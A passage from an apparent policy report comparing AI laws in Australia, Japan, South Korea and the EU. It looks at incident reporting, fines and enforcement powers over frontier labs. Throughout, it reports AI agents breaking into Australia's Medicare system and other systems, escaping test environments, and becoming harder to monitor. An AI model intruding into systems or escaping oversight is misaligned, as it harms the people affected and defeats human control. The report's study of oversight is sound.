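It is less clear whether OpenAI broke the criminal law. Head Topics says the agent broke no current law, but the reason the federal police gave parliament for not investigating was that nobody had formally reported a crime. No court has considered the question. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, said there should never be an argument that "someone didn't know the computer was loaded", which suggests he thought existing offences might not cover an act that no human had intended.

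### A law promised again

The government first considered new reporting rules in September. The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026) reported that AI laws starting in 2027 might make companies report breaches, and that the breach had led to closer scrutiny of data-centre approvals. Labs need permission to build in Sydney, so the investment that may have encouraged restraint in 2025 also gave Canberra an approval it could withhold.

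On 10 November Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced a much firmer plan, under which a new regulator would enforce safety and security standards on all frontier AI companies operating in Australia. Companies would have to allow independent evaluation of their models, maintain security controls throughout development and deployment, and quickly notify the government of incidents, according to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026). They would face "significant penalties" for refusing. The AI Safety Institute would do the independent evaluations (Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026)).

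This plan is narrower than the guardrails because it leaves out recruitment software and other uses of AI by ordinary businesses, which should reduce domestic opposition. It is also stricter towards the labs because it names the evaluator, promises penalties and adds the duty to report to government that the 2024 proposal lacked. It covers only frontier developers and so falls almost entirely on foreign companies, but the fear of seeming protectionist did not stop Albanese from announcing it.

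He also accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review the government commissioned after the breach. The review suggested a new offence for a company whose model "engages in harmful conduct" if the company had failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it. It also recommended considering compulsory reports, within a set time, of cyber incidents and of "misaligned" behaviour, meaning a model acts against its developer's or user's intentions. Covering misaligned behaviour would be valuable because it could include a case like Medicare, in which nobody was hurt. Head Topics adds that companies reporting promptly could expect some protection from penalties. This makes sense when the developer may be the only party that knows what happened, although a generous exemption would weaken the incentive to prevent incidents.

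News reports differed on how settled the reporting duty was. CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website* reported that Australia "will make it mandatory" for companies to report immediately, while EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) noted that the review only asked officials to consider reporting rules and set no start date. Albanese promised a duty, but he had not introduced a bill by the start of December and planned to do so in 2027. He expected to finish the national standards by the end of 2026, but a regulator could not punish anyone under them without the legislation.

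OpenAI and Anthropic did not publicly oppose the reporting duty, and told the committee in October that they would welcome a law requiring them to report breaches by their agents. Such a law would have been hard for them to oppose when they had just had to explain several breaches, and reporting incidents is easier to agree to than independent evaluation. Still, their answer makes it harder to argue that a modest reporting law would have driven them out of Australia.

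Staffing may be a bigger obstacle. The institute was still hiring in March. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked about the people who would test models and investigate incidents: "Where are those people in the plan?" If the regulator cannot find enough of them, it may have to rely on the labs' own accounts, even with full legal powers.

The Medicare incident clearly firmed up the government's stated intentions. The government had ruled out a dedicated AI act in December 2025, but less than two months after the breach became public it was promising one at level five. It had begun giving AI more attention before Albanese knew about the intrusion, since he had created an Office of AI in his own department by mid-August (The Medical Republic's *AI leadership late, but welcome, says healthcare expert*). His office knew about the breach by the time Australia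 signed the September call, so it may have influenced that decision too.

Australia's government was itself the victim, and it had learned that a lab could know about a break-in for four weeks without telling it. A duty to notify was the obvious remedy for this failure of voluntary disclosure. The size of the harm cannot explain the response. Albanese called the direct implications minor. In Canada, after eight people died at Tumbler Ridge, the government obtained promises from OpenAI about police referrals but did not propose a regulator for frontier models.

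None of this had changed the law by December 2026, so a lab that discovered another intrusion into an Australian system could still choose whether to report it. The governing party had accepted the case for binding rules in 2024, consulted on them in detail and then dropped them after its economic advisers objected, so its promise to legislate in 2027 should be treated with some caution.

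## Japan and South Korea: AI laws with weak sanctions

Japan and South Korea both enacted national AI laws, which Canada had failed to do and Britain and Australia had only promised to do. Japan and South Korea are military allies of the United States and negotiated with it over tariffs in 2025, so dependence on Washington did not make an AI law impossible.

South Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act on 26 December 2024, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. The act places duties on companies, including one that applies only to developers of the largest models. Japan's AI Promotion Act, which parliament passed on 28 May 2025, mostly sets tasks for the government. A frontier lab that ignored either law would face almost no penalty.

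| | Japan's AI Promotion Act | South Korea's AI Basic Act |
|---|---|---|
| Main duty on a frontier lab | Cooperate with government measures | Assess and reduce risks, monitor safety incidents, send the results to the ministry |
| Computing threshold | None | 10^26 operations |
| Local representative | Not required | Required of large foreign providers with no Korean address |
| Highest fine | None | 30 million won, about $20,400 |
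| Level of firmness | 4 in form, nearer 1 in substance | 4 |

### What the Japanese Act asks of a lab

Japanese Law Translation's *Act on Promotion of Research and Development* (2025) is the official English text of Japan's AI law. Of its 28 articles, Article 7 matters most to a frontier lab. Under it, anyone who develops or provides products or services that use AI "must cooperate" with the measures national and local governments take under the Act. Universities and other research bodies need only endeavour to cooperate. Chambers' *AI Regulation in Japan* advises foreign companies planning AI business in Japan to take the Act into account, because it probably covers them.

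The Act's measures are mild. Under Article 13, the government issues guidelines that follow international norms, such as the Hiroshima code that Japan had steered through the G7. Under Article 16, it gathers information about AI, analyses cases in which misuse has infringed people's rights, and gives companies guidance or advice. The Act also created a strategic headquarters made up of all ministers and chaired by the prime minister. Article 25 lets the headquarters request documents from public bodies. It may also ask anyone else, including OpenAI, for cooperation when it finds this "particularly necessary".

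Officials can make requests under the Act but cannot compel anyone to comply. They cannot enter an office, seize records, order changes to a model or take it off the market, and the Act contains no fines. A lab that refused to hand over a test report would at most breach a general duty to cooperate, and no authority is responsible for declaring a breach. The duty is at level four on the scale because it is in a statute. But the Act doesn't name any document that a lab must produce, so in practice its demand for safety information is not much stronger than a general appeal.

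*For the Future of AI Governance, Look to Asia* (Haggard and McKinney, 2026) says that the Japanese and Korean laws address incident reporting, but this overstates what the Japanese law does. Article 16 of that law directs the government to study cases of harm, but nobody has to report a case to it.

Japanese companies may still treat ministry guidance as an order, as Schwab and colleagues were told, and a company that needs permits or public contracts has good reason to. Officials cannot openly withhold either in response, because Japan's Administrative Procedure Act forbids them to treat a company badly for declining to follow guidance. A foreign lab with a sales office in Tokyo also needs much less from the ministries than a Japanese bank does.

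The government tried this approach on an American developer in January 2026, when the Cabinet Office asked X to stop its chatbot, Grok, from producing sexualised images of real people. The minister responsible for AI said she would consider every option. The AI Promotion Act gave her no power to penalise X, so she would have needed another law to take firmer action.

### Why Japan left out penalties

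Japanese officials preferred guidelines years before any pressure from the second Trump administration. In 2021 the economy ministry concluded that binding rules for AI across all sectors were unnecessary for the time being.

Japan wavered in early 2024, when the government signalled that it favoured strong regulation, according to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. That February, a working group in the ruling Liberal Democratic Party drafted a law that would have required developers of the most advanced models to test them for safety and report to the government, with penalties if they did not comply. If the law had passed, Japan would have had binding duties on frontier labs at about the same time as the EU.

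Japan's government chose to promote AI rather than impose heavy penalties. According to the OECD's summary, it did so because Japan had fallen behind in developing and using AI and the public was worried about the risks. In a 2024 white paper, the communications ministry reported that about 9 per cent of people in Japan had used generative AI, compared with 46 per cent in the United States. Fear of AI may have been one reason for the low use, so a minister could argue that some regulation would help adoption. But heavy penalties would not have helped a country whose companies had hardly started working with AI.

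Ministers also wanted to attract developers, and said that Japan should be the most AI-friendly country in the world. Since 2019, Japanese copyright law had allowed companies to train models on protected works, a concession that Australia later refused to OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI opened its first Asian office in Tokyo in April 2024, two months after the party's working group proposed penalties. Like Amazon's investment in Australia, this suggests that the prospect of a firmer law did not deter developers. The Japanese company SoftBank, one of OpenAI's largest investors, announced a joint venture with it in February 2025, the same month the cabinet sent the AI bill to parliament.

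American tariffs came too late to explain why Japan's AI law has no penalties. A government expert panel had already drafted a report in December 2024 that relied mainly on companies' own efforts and existing laws. When President Trump announced his broad tariffs the following April, parliament already had a bill without penalties. Officials might have guessed after the American election that a strict law would cause trouble with the United States, but the reasons they gave were domestic and consistent with what they had said since 2021.

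The Act may become stricter. Its supplementary provisions require the government to review how it is working in light of international policy trends and to act on what it finds, but they set no date for the review. Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding Japan's AI Promotion Act* treats the law as a significant move away from a purely voluntary approach, which is a fair description of its form. A later Japanese government could amend the statute to add a reporting duty and a fine, whereas Britain would need a new law.

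### What the Korean Act asks of a lab

South Korea's law goes further. The relevant duty is in Article 32, which covers large-scale AI. Shin & Kim, a Seoul law firm that took part in discussions on the Act, lists three conditions in its *AI Basic Act Update* (2026). A system must have used at least 10^26 computing operations in training, apply cutting-edge technology, and be likely to have a widespread and significant impact on people's basic rights. A lab could therefore cross the computing threshold and still dispute whether the Act covers its model.

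If the Act does cover the model, the developer must identify, assess and reduce the model's risks throughout its life, and set up a system to monitor and respond to safety incidents. The developer must submit the results of both to the Minister of Science and ICT, who decides how companies should carry out these duties and what they should submit.

The ministry is therefore entitled to a report, which is more than the British, Canadian or Australian government can demand. But the report is the lab's own account. Article 32 does not require an outside assessor to repeat the tests, and it does not give the government access to unreleased models. It requires a system for handling incidents but sets no deadline for reporting a particular incident. If an OpenAI agent had broken into a Korean health portal instead of an Australian one, Article 32 alone would not clearly have forced the company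 to notify the South Korean government within days.

Article 30 does not create a binding duty to evaluate frontier models, although Schwab and colleagues count it as a binding evaluation duty. Its title in the official table of contents, from the Korea Legislation Research Institute (2026), is "Support for verification and certification of AI safety and trustworthiness". Under the article, providers of high-impact AI, meaning systems used in areas such as hiring or medical devices, should try to get certified. Article 32 comes closer to a binding duty, since a developer can hardly assess risks without testing for them, but it leaves the choice of tests largely open.

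The ministry had not finished filling these gaps by August 2026, and Haggard and McKinney expected it to be writing safety notices and guidelines into 2027. They point out that almost all methods for evaluating models were built in English, so a test that a lab ran in California may miss a dangerous answer in Korean. The Korean AI Safety Institute, which has drafted the safety guideline, could help by evaluating models in Korean. A lab could not replace that work by publishing its existing results.

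### Which models cross the threshold

Nobody outside the labs can be certain which models the Act covers. In September 2025 the Asia Business Daily reported that no model, Korean or foreign, had reached 10^26 operations, though the government expected some to do so soon. But OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and xAI's Grok 4 were already out by then, and the research organisation Epoch AI has estimated that GPT-4.5 used 3.8 times that amount and Grok 4 five times.

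Epoch's figures are estimates, because developers seldom publish how much computing they use. They could be wrong by a wide margin, but an estimate of five times the threshold leaves a lot of room for error. Labs have also kept training larger models since then. Several American models therefore probably meet the computing condition now. No Korean model did when the Act took effect.

The uncertainty weakens the law because the ministry needs the training figure to know whether a duty applies, and the developer holds that figure. If a lab stayed silent, officials would struggle to challenge it unless they were willing to open an investigation based on an outside estimate.

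### The fine in dollars

The highest administrative fine is 30 million won, or about $20,400 according to a Reuters conversion cited by PYMNTS. OpenAI's finance chief said the company's annualised revenue passed $20 billion in 2025. At that rate, OpenAI would earn the maximum fine in roughly 32 seconds. If the ministry could impose the maximum every day for a year, the total would be about $7.4 million, or less than 0.04 per cent of that revenue.

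The maximum Korean fine is about $20,000, compared with $500,000 in the earlier hypothetical example. It is also far less than a lab could be fined at home, since California can fine a developer up to $1 million for a violation of SB 53.

Chambers' *Korea Releases Draft Enforcement Decree of the AI Framework Act* lists three grounds for a fine: failing to tell users in advance that a service runs on AI, failing to appoint a required local representative, and disobeying a corrective order. Failing to submit safety results under Article 32 is not among them, so the ministry would first have to investigate the developer and order it to comply, and could fine it only if it disobeyed.

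The ministry can order a company to stop a violation as well as correct it. Taken literally, an order to stop could require a developer to withdraw a model until it files the report, but the fine for disobeying is also 30 million won. A lab would probably worry more about public embarrassment and the risk to contracts with Korean banks and ministries than about the fine.

In 2022, South Korea's privacy regulator fined Google and Meta about 100 billion won, more than 3,000 times the AI Act's maximum. Ko, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *South Korea Trends and Developments*, report that another regulator wanted to raise the penalty for forcing app developers to use a store's own payment system from 3 to 6 per cent of relevant revenue. Korean legislators had therefore already tied penalties to company revenue, but they gave the AI Act a fixed maximum.

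The same lawyers describe a case closer to the AI Act. In November 2024 the science ministry fined Meta for failing to report an Instagram outage. The ministry was thus willing to punish an American company for not reporting an incident, but the fine was only 5 million won, about $3,400, and came eight months after the outage.

### Local representatives and the grace period

A foreign company with no address or place of business in South Korea must appoint a representative there if it is large enough. Shin & Kim list the tests, and meeting any one of them is sufficient:

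- total revenue of at least 1 trillion won (about $680 million) in the previous year
- AI revenue of at least 10 billion won (about $6.8 million) in the previous year
- more than a million Korean users a day, on average, over the last three months of the previous year
- an earlier fine for disobeying a corrective order.

The leading American labs would all meet the revenue tests. The representative's tasks include helping to submit the safety results. If a company refuses to appoint a representative, the ministry can fine it up to 30 million won, though it may have trouble collecting.

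Haggard and McKinney, writing seven months after the Act took effect, describe this requirement but do not name a lab that had appointed anyone. Some labs may not need to, such as OpenAI, which opened an office in Seoul in September 2025. If that office counts as its place of business, the requirement does not apply to OpenAI, and the ministry could deal with the office directly, to much the same effect.

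The ministry had also promised not to enforce most of the law for at least a year. Until at least 22 January 2027, it would impose no fines and investigate only in exceptional cases. Digital Today's *South Korea to enforce AI Framework Act requiring watermarking of AI-generated content* lists deaths, human rights violations and national damage as grounds for an investigation, and calls the arrangement a "de facto deferral of regulation". The duties were legally binding during that period, but labs faced little risk of punishment for breaking them.

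*South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026) describes South Korea as the first country to set formal safety requirements for frontier systems. This is true of countries, but the EU and California already had rules in force. In its first year, the Korean law relied on voluntary compliance almost as much as the arrangements it was meant to improve on.

### Where the Korean law's weakness came from

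South Korea's science ministry had been planning an AI law since 2019, starting from the principle of allowing AI first and regulating it later. Civil society groups objected, and in 2023 the National Human Rights Commission recommended deleting the principle. The bill lapsed when the parliamentary session ended in 2024.

Legislators proposed 19 more bills in the next session, and a committee merged them in November 2024. The merged bill left out the principle. The duties on companies seem to have been included partly to win support from progressive lawmakers and activists, who wanted something like the EU's AI Act. The chairman of the judiciary committee told colleagues to pass the bill and fix the unfinished parts by amendment.

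The ministry therefore got its law by combining support for industry with regulation. The official table of contents lists 17 articles in the chapter on developing AI and its industry and 10 in the chapter on ethics and trust. The numbering shows that legislators later inserted three articles, all on subsidies for users or research institutes. When the Ministry of Science and ICT (2025) published the draft rules for applying the Act in November 2025, it said it had focused on "promoting rather than regulating", in view of international trends and the growth of the domestic industry.

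South Korean politicians set the maximum fine in December 2024, before Trump took office and well before the tariff talks, so American pressure in 2025 cannot have lowered it. That pressure could have influenced the grace period, which the ministry settled during 2025, but the ministry also had good domestic reasons for it. It published several of its final guidelines on the day the law took effect and at least one a few days later, so companies could not have prepared properly. Korean startups complained that the rules were a burden they did not understand. In April 2025 a group of legislators had proposed postponing the duties for three years, and a one-year grace period was a compromise with people who shared their view.

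### American objections and the trade agreements

American industry had lobbied over the Korean law since 2021. In the autumn of 2025, CCIA, a trade association whose members include Google and Meta, commented on the draft rules (CCIA, 2025). Its opening list of main concerns covered the rules on transparency, high-impact AI and impact assessments, and the ministry's procedures, but not the safety duty on the largest models. CCIA also complained that the law grouped together companies that build AI and those that add it to their own services.

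BSA, which represents Microsoft and OpenAI among others, asked the ministry not to require outside certification or verification, and to simplify reporting. *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), from ITIF, a Washington think tank whose donors include technology companies, recommended that the National Assembly narrow the law's definitions and fix what it called "blunt regulatory triggers".

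The ministry turned down some of the lobbyists' requests. CCIA wanted "user" to mean the person who finally receives an AI product, but the ministry's guidelines count a company that buys hiring software as a user, even though the software evaluates job applicants. The ministry also did not postpone the Act. The outcome on outside verification matched BSA's request, but the ministry had little to concede because the statute had never required labs to undergo it.

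American trade officials had more complaints about South Korea, and AI was not the main one. They objected to plans to regulate large online platforms, proposals to make content companies pay network operators for traffic, and limits on sending map data abroad. These disputes became part of the tariff negotiations. In a joint fact sheet of 14 November 2025, the two governments promised to ensure that Korean laws and policies on digital services do not discriminate against American companies or create unnecessary barriers for them. The fact sheet names platform regulation and network fees as examples but does not mention the AI Basic Act.

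The Act fares better under the part of that commitment on discrimination than under the part on unnecessary barriers. It applies the same duties to Korean and foreign companies, so it does not discriminate on its face. An American negotiator could still argue that requiring a local representative is an unnecessary barrier, or that the safety duty discriminates in effect because it reaches only American models in practice. Seoul could reasonably answer that California, where most of the affected labs are based, uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations.

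South Korea promised to invest $350 billion in the United States in exchange for a tariff of 15 per cent on most of its goods, instead of a threatened 25 per cent. Japan had made a similar deal in July 2025, promising $550 billion. In October both countries signed non-binding technology agreements with Washington, as Britain had in September, endorsing AI policy that supports innovation. Korean ministers deciding how strictly to apply the country's AI law, which had a maximum fine of $20,400, would have known how much South Korea could lose in a dispute with the United States.

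The ministry's own explanation is enough to account for the grace period, and no minute or letter links Korea's enforcement plans to the trade deal. The Korean government may still have softened those plans to protect the deal. The timing is suggestive, because the ministry published its draft rules on 12 November, two days before the fact sheet. However, it had circulated an earlier draft in September, and the statute required the rules to be ready by January.

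The International Trade Administration, part of the US Commerce Department, also advised American exporters on how to comply with the Korean law. It told them to distinguish the duties for high-impact AI from those for the largest models and to check whether they needed a Korean representative. Such advice is routine, but it is weak evidence that the department expected the law to last.

### Equal rules for Korean companies

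The South Korean government can truthfully say that it did not write its AI law to target foreign companies, a defence that Australia and Canada mostly lacked. The rules on labelling AI content and on high-impact systems bind large Korean companies as well as American ones. In 2025 Naver had about 63 per cent of the domestic search market, compared with about 30 per cent for Google, and Kakao dominated messaging. Both Naver and Kakao are Korean companies that build AI products.

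The safety duty is harder to defend in that way, because no Korean company had trained a model big enough for it to apply. That may change, because the government is paying for the development of large Korean models, which Haggard and McKinney describe as frontier-scale systems that the country means to control itself. If one passes 10^26 operations, its developer will owe the ministry the same report as OpenAI. The threshold looks less like a trade barrier if domestic companies also hope to reach it.

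A domestic industry also gives legislators a reason to keep penalties low. A fine of 30 million won is negligible for Google but could hurt a startup in Seoul, and Korean startups were among the law's critics. A fine based on a percentage of revenue would have solved this by scaling with company size. But it would also have exposed Naver and Kakao to heavy fines, just as the government was urging them to catch up with American companies. Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea's New AI Framework Act* calls the result a "moderate enforcement approach". That overstates how strict the law is, because its largest fine is the same for every company.

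### How much Washington explains

Japan and South Korea passed AI laws despite their dependence on the United States, and that dependence does little to explain why the sanctions were so weak. Japan had left penalties out of its bill, and South Korea had fixed its maximum fine, before the tariff talks began. Officials in both countries had wanted light rules for years and said so. They treated their own companies just as leniently, which is consistent with a sincere preference for light rules.

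Dependence explains more about enforcement. A government can pass a law while relations are calm and then hesitate to use it when a $350 billion agreement is at risk. The Korean grace period is consistent with that, as is the governing party's decision in the summer of 2025 to postpone a platform bill because of the trade talks. That bill would have directly affected Google and Apple, and Washington objected loudly to it. American companies also objected to parts of the AI Basic Act, but it took effect on time, probably because it would cost them so little, in which case its weak sanctions helped it survive.

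A firmer law might not have driven American labs away. Haggard and McKinney point out that Korean companies make the great majority of the fast memory chips needed for frontier training, and that Japanese companies dominate the supply of silicon wafers. American labs therefore depend more on these two countries than on Canada or Australia. Withholding chips over a missing safety report would be absurd, and would hurt Samsung as much as OpenAI. But this mutual dependence makes a lab less likely to abandon South Korea over a reporting duty it already has to meet in California and the EU.

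The ministry will be able to end the grace period in January 2027 without asking the National Assembly. Doing so would show whether it is willing to enforce the safety duty against an American lab. It could not make the fine big enough to matter, because the Act itself caps it at 30 million won.

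## The European Union: binding duties on the same companies

The European Commission, which enforces the EU's AI Act against developers of general-purpose models, can fine a frontier lab up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. On OpenAI's annualised revenue of $20 billion in 2025, the maximum would be about $600 million. That is roughly 29,000 times the maximum South Korean fine for disobeying an order, which is about $20,400.

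The EU also depends on American technology. The AP report *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*, published by KIRO 7, describes the EU's "deep reliance" on companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and ranks it a distant third in AI behind the United States and China. So dependence alone cannot explain why other governments stayed with voluntary disclosure.

The EU nearly stayed with voluntary disclosure as well. In November 2023, while negotiators were settling the AI Act's final text, the French, German and Italian governments proposed that developers of the largest models follow codes of conduct, with no penalties at first. France and Germany each had a young developer to protect, Mistral and Aleph Alpha. The European Parliament insisted on legal duties and got them in a deal that December, thirteen months before President Trump returned to office.

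### What the Act requires of a lab

Any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU must keep technical documentation up to date, explain the model's capabilities and limits to businesses building on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content.

Article 55 adds duties for models with "systemic risk", meaning their abilities could cause large-scale harm. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations poses this risk, a tenth of the threshold in California and South Korea. Epoch AI estimates that at least one model from the French company Mistral exceeds the EU threshold, so the EU can answer the charge of protectionism better than Australia or Canada could.

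A developer of such a model must:

- evaluate it by recognised methods, including adversarial testing, and document the results
- assess and reduce the systemic risks, which according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) include weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and cyber attacks
- keep track of serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body for these models, "without undue delay"
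- protect the model and the hardware it runs on against theft and intrusion.

Publishing a model for anyone to download does not exempt its developer from these duties (Arab 48, *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي*, 2026). The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but developers have until August 2027 to bring models already on the market into compliance.

### The code of practice

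The Act leaves many details open, such as which tests count and how long "undue delay" is. Independent experts filled in much of this detail in a code of practice, which the Commission published on 10 July 2025. Its three chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The last applies only to developers of models with systemic risk.

Signing the code is voluntary and does not change a company's legal duties under the Act. Signatories can use the code as a recognised way to show that they comply, while other companies must prove compliance by other means. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed. Meta refused in July 2025, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

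Under the code, a signatory must send a first report within two days if its model has seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure, and within five days if the model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach. By its own account, OpenAI told Australia's government about the Medicare intrusion roughly four weeks after learning of it.

Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, told Portuguese journalists in November 2026 that the Act obliges developers of very capable models to have external experts test them, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Article 55 does not mention external experts. The code asks signatories to use independent evaluators, unless the model is no riskier than one already shown to be safe or they cannot find anyone qualified. Virkkunen's description therefore overstates the Act but is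 roughly right about the code, and Meta could contest it.

### Who sees the information

Most of what the labs must disclose goes to the Commission, which has to keep business secrets confidential.

| Information | Who receives it |
|---|---|
| Summary of training content | The public |
| Technical documentation, including test results | The AI Office, on request |
| Capabilities and limitations | Businesses building on the model |
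| Safety framework and a risk report on each model (code signatories) | The AI Office; the public gets a summary only where that helps to assess or reduce risk |
| Serious incidents | The AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate |

The only document the Act requires every developer to publish is a summary of the content used to train its model. This summary was designed with copyright holders in mind and reveals little about whether the model could help someone make a nerve agent. The French public may therefore learn no more about a model's dangers than the Canadian public, though the European Commission can learn far more than the Canadian government.

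### Powers since August 2026

For the first year, the AI Office could not fine anyone under these rules. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to demand documents, evaluate models itself, order corrections, restrict or recall models, and impose fines.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) describes the access a lab must give when the European Commission decides to evaluate its model. The Commission can ask for the source code, the model weights (the trained numbers that make up the model) and the infrastructure that hosts it. It can ask for every level of access the lab's own employees have. It can also make the lab switch off any logging that would record what the evaluators did, so the lab cannot learn which tests to prepare for next time. AISI has tested models with some safeguards off, but only because labs agreed.

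If the Commission uses outside experts, it must check whether they have had contracts with the lab, or any other provider, in at least the previous 12 months. This check could rule out many of the best-qualified evaluators, because evaluators have often gained their experience of frontier models by working with the labs.

Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the lab its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. But if it sees an urgent risk of serious damage and an apparent breach of the Act, it can keep a model off the market before opening proceedings. These powers put the EU's demand at level five on the scale.

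### The first requests for information

OpenAI and Anthropic each told the Commission privately about that summer's break-ins before they became public, according to an official cited in The Financial Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The two labs also handed over documents voluntarily. The AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report cited in Constantin (2026), *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. Ministers in London, Ottawa and Canberra had no equivalent power when a lab's voluntary answer fell short.

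The European Commission sent information requests to AI companies in late August 2026. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported on 26 August that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received them. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of requests. One asked developers of some of the most advanced models about security, external evaluation and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published training summaries or joined informal talks with the AI Office. On that account, most of the companies received requests because of a copyright problem, and fewer had to answer questions about safety.

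A lab that gives an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer risks a fine. All the companies replied, but Virkkunen was still dissatisfied in November. On 6 November the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about how many incidents had occurred, which had affected Europe, which models had caused them and what the companies had changed since. Uuk (2026) adds in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

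Virkkunen said that the labs had been filing incident reports, but that these did not give her the full picture. She had learned of some incidents from the press, and thought that the companies sometimes did not know what their agents were doing, according to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques*. Developers cannot report incidents they do not know about. A reporting duty can give them a reason to look, but only if the regulator punishes failure to monitor agents as well as failure to report.

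By the start of December the Commission had not announced any fine or order against a model under these rules. The most recent part of the Act to take effect, on 2 December, was a ban on AI systems that produce sexual images of people without their consent, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

### Whether the Act covers models in testing

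The Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. Because the summer's incidents happened during tests, some lawyers conclude that the Commission cannot act against the labs over them. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official as saying that the Commission will not apply the rules during testing. The official added that the Act does apply if a model gets out of its test environment and affects the EU market, and said this happened with Hugging Face.

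This reading makes sense as policy, because the exemption presumably exists to protect experiments that stay inside the laboratory. Its legal basis is weaker, because the exemption depends on whether the company has put the model on the market, and an agent's escape does not by itself put the model on the market. The Commission would have a stronger case if the escaped agent ran on a model already on sale. Virkkunen has taken an even broader position than the official, saying that the rules cover a model's whole life cycle.

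The answer also determines what the Commission can inspect. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, writes that the Commission can evaluate models before release. If the lawyers are right, a lab could refuse such an evaluation, and the EU would have a weaker claim to access an unreleased model than AISI has through its voluntary agreements. No court had ruled on this by December 2026.

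### What the rules have cost

In April 2025 Bloomberg reported that the American mission to the EU had written to the Commission opposing the draft code. The Commission published the code ten weeks after the original deadline, and the duties took effect on time in August. President Trump has threatened tariffs over EU digital law, though mostly over taxes, platform rules and antitrust fines. The Commission still fined Google €890 million in July 2026 under its competition rules for large platforms, as etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports, and sent its first AI information requests the following month. But an information request puts little burden on a lab, and it is not yet known how Washington would respond to a large fine under the AI Act.

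Europeans also get some models late. The AI Act can explain only part of this, since Britain has delays too and has no such law. Meta withheld its multimodal Llama models from the EU in 2024, more than a year before the Act's duties on general-purpose models applied, citing unpredictable regulation. At the time, it was in a dispute with privacy regulators over training AI on Europeans' posts.

The most visible retreat was the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments that came into force on 27 July 2026. It postponed the rules for high-risk uses, such as recruitment software and credit scoring, from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI built into products such as medical devices and lifts to August 2028. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the official reasons were that technical standards were late and national authorities were not ready.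 Haggard and McKinney write that the duties on general-purpose models "survived intact".

Schwab and colleagues report that Leicht sees the Act's repeated delays as a sign that it has faltered, and considers enforcement against frontier developers politically fragile. He may prove right about enforcement, but the delays do not look like a concession to Washington. The amendments gave more time to the banks, employers and manufacturers that use AI, many of them European. The American labs got no more time to meet their safety duties, and only four extra months to add machine-readable marks to the output of generative systems already on sale.

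### What a single middle power lacks

A lab that left the EU would lose customers in 27 countries with about 450 million people. This makes the EU's threat of a 3 per cent fine more credible than Canada's would have been under its lapsed bill, which set the same percentage.

The EU's advantage in staff is smaller than one might expect. *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* (Pisonero Hernández) reports Virkkunen's figures of more than 140 employees at the AI Office, including over 40 in its AI safety unit. The Commission was adding 38 people as enforcement began, and in June it appointed a panel of 60 independent experts to advise it, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). Britain's AISI had more technical staff than the EU's safety unit but no power to compel a lab, so a shortage of experts does not explain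 the difference between the two.

The Commission is building secure facilities to test advanced models itself. In an open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk summarises, three advocacy groups say it needs them because the Act's most demanding duties rest on what the labs declare about themselves. The groups ask for the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results. Until the Commission can do this, it has strong legal powers over the labs' reports but cannot fully check them.

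The date of the law may matter more than the staff. EU legislators adopted the Act in June 2024 and wrote the later start dates into it. After Trump's return, the duties on frontier labs would take effect unless the Commission proposed to stop them and both the Parliament and the member states agreed. Inaction would therefore lead to binding duties in the EU, while it kept the voluntary system in place in Britain, Canada and Australia, so the same reluctance to provoke Washington could have produced opposite results.

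Passing a law early was not enough by itself. South Korea's legislators also passed theirs before Trump took office, but they set a tiny fine. A country can choose the size of its fine and hire more experts on its own, but it can only get a market like the EU's by acting with others.

### Whether EU disclosure spreads to other countries

A government might reasonably decline to legislate if EU law already protects its citizens. Companies often apply EU rules everywhere because maintaining two versions of a product costs more than following the stricter rule, a pattern known as the Brussels effect. The standard example is the EU's privacy law, the GDPR, which led firms to rebuild their systems for storing and processing data. Few then had a reason to keep a weaker system for other markets.

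According to Schwab and colleagues, Christoph thinks AI will be different because a lab can give the EU a full risk assessment and everyone else the minimum without changing the model. He makes an exception for EU rules that require a lab to make the model itself safer, since that change would reach all its users, but only if the EU specifies what it wants early enough to influence training.

Iradukunda argues the opposite in the same study. The safety measures in the code of practice apply to the model, not to the products built on it, so a signatory could offer Europeans more protection than anyone else only by customising its models. That would be expensive, so she concludes that the code sets a worldwide baseline for the companies that sign it.

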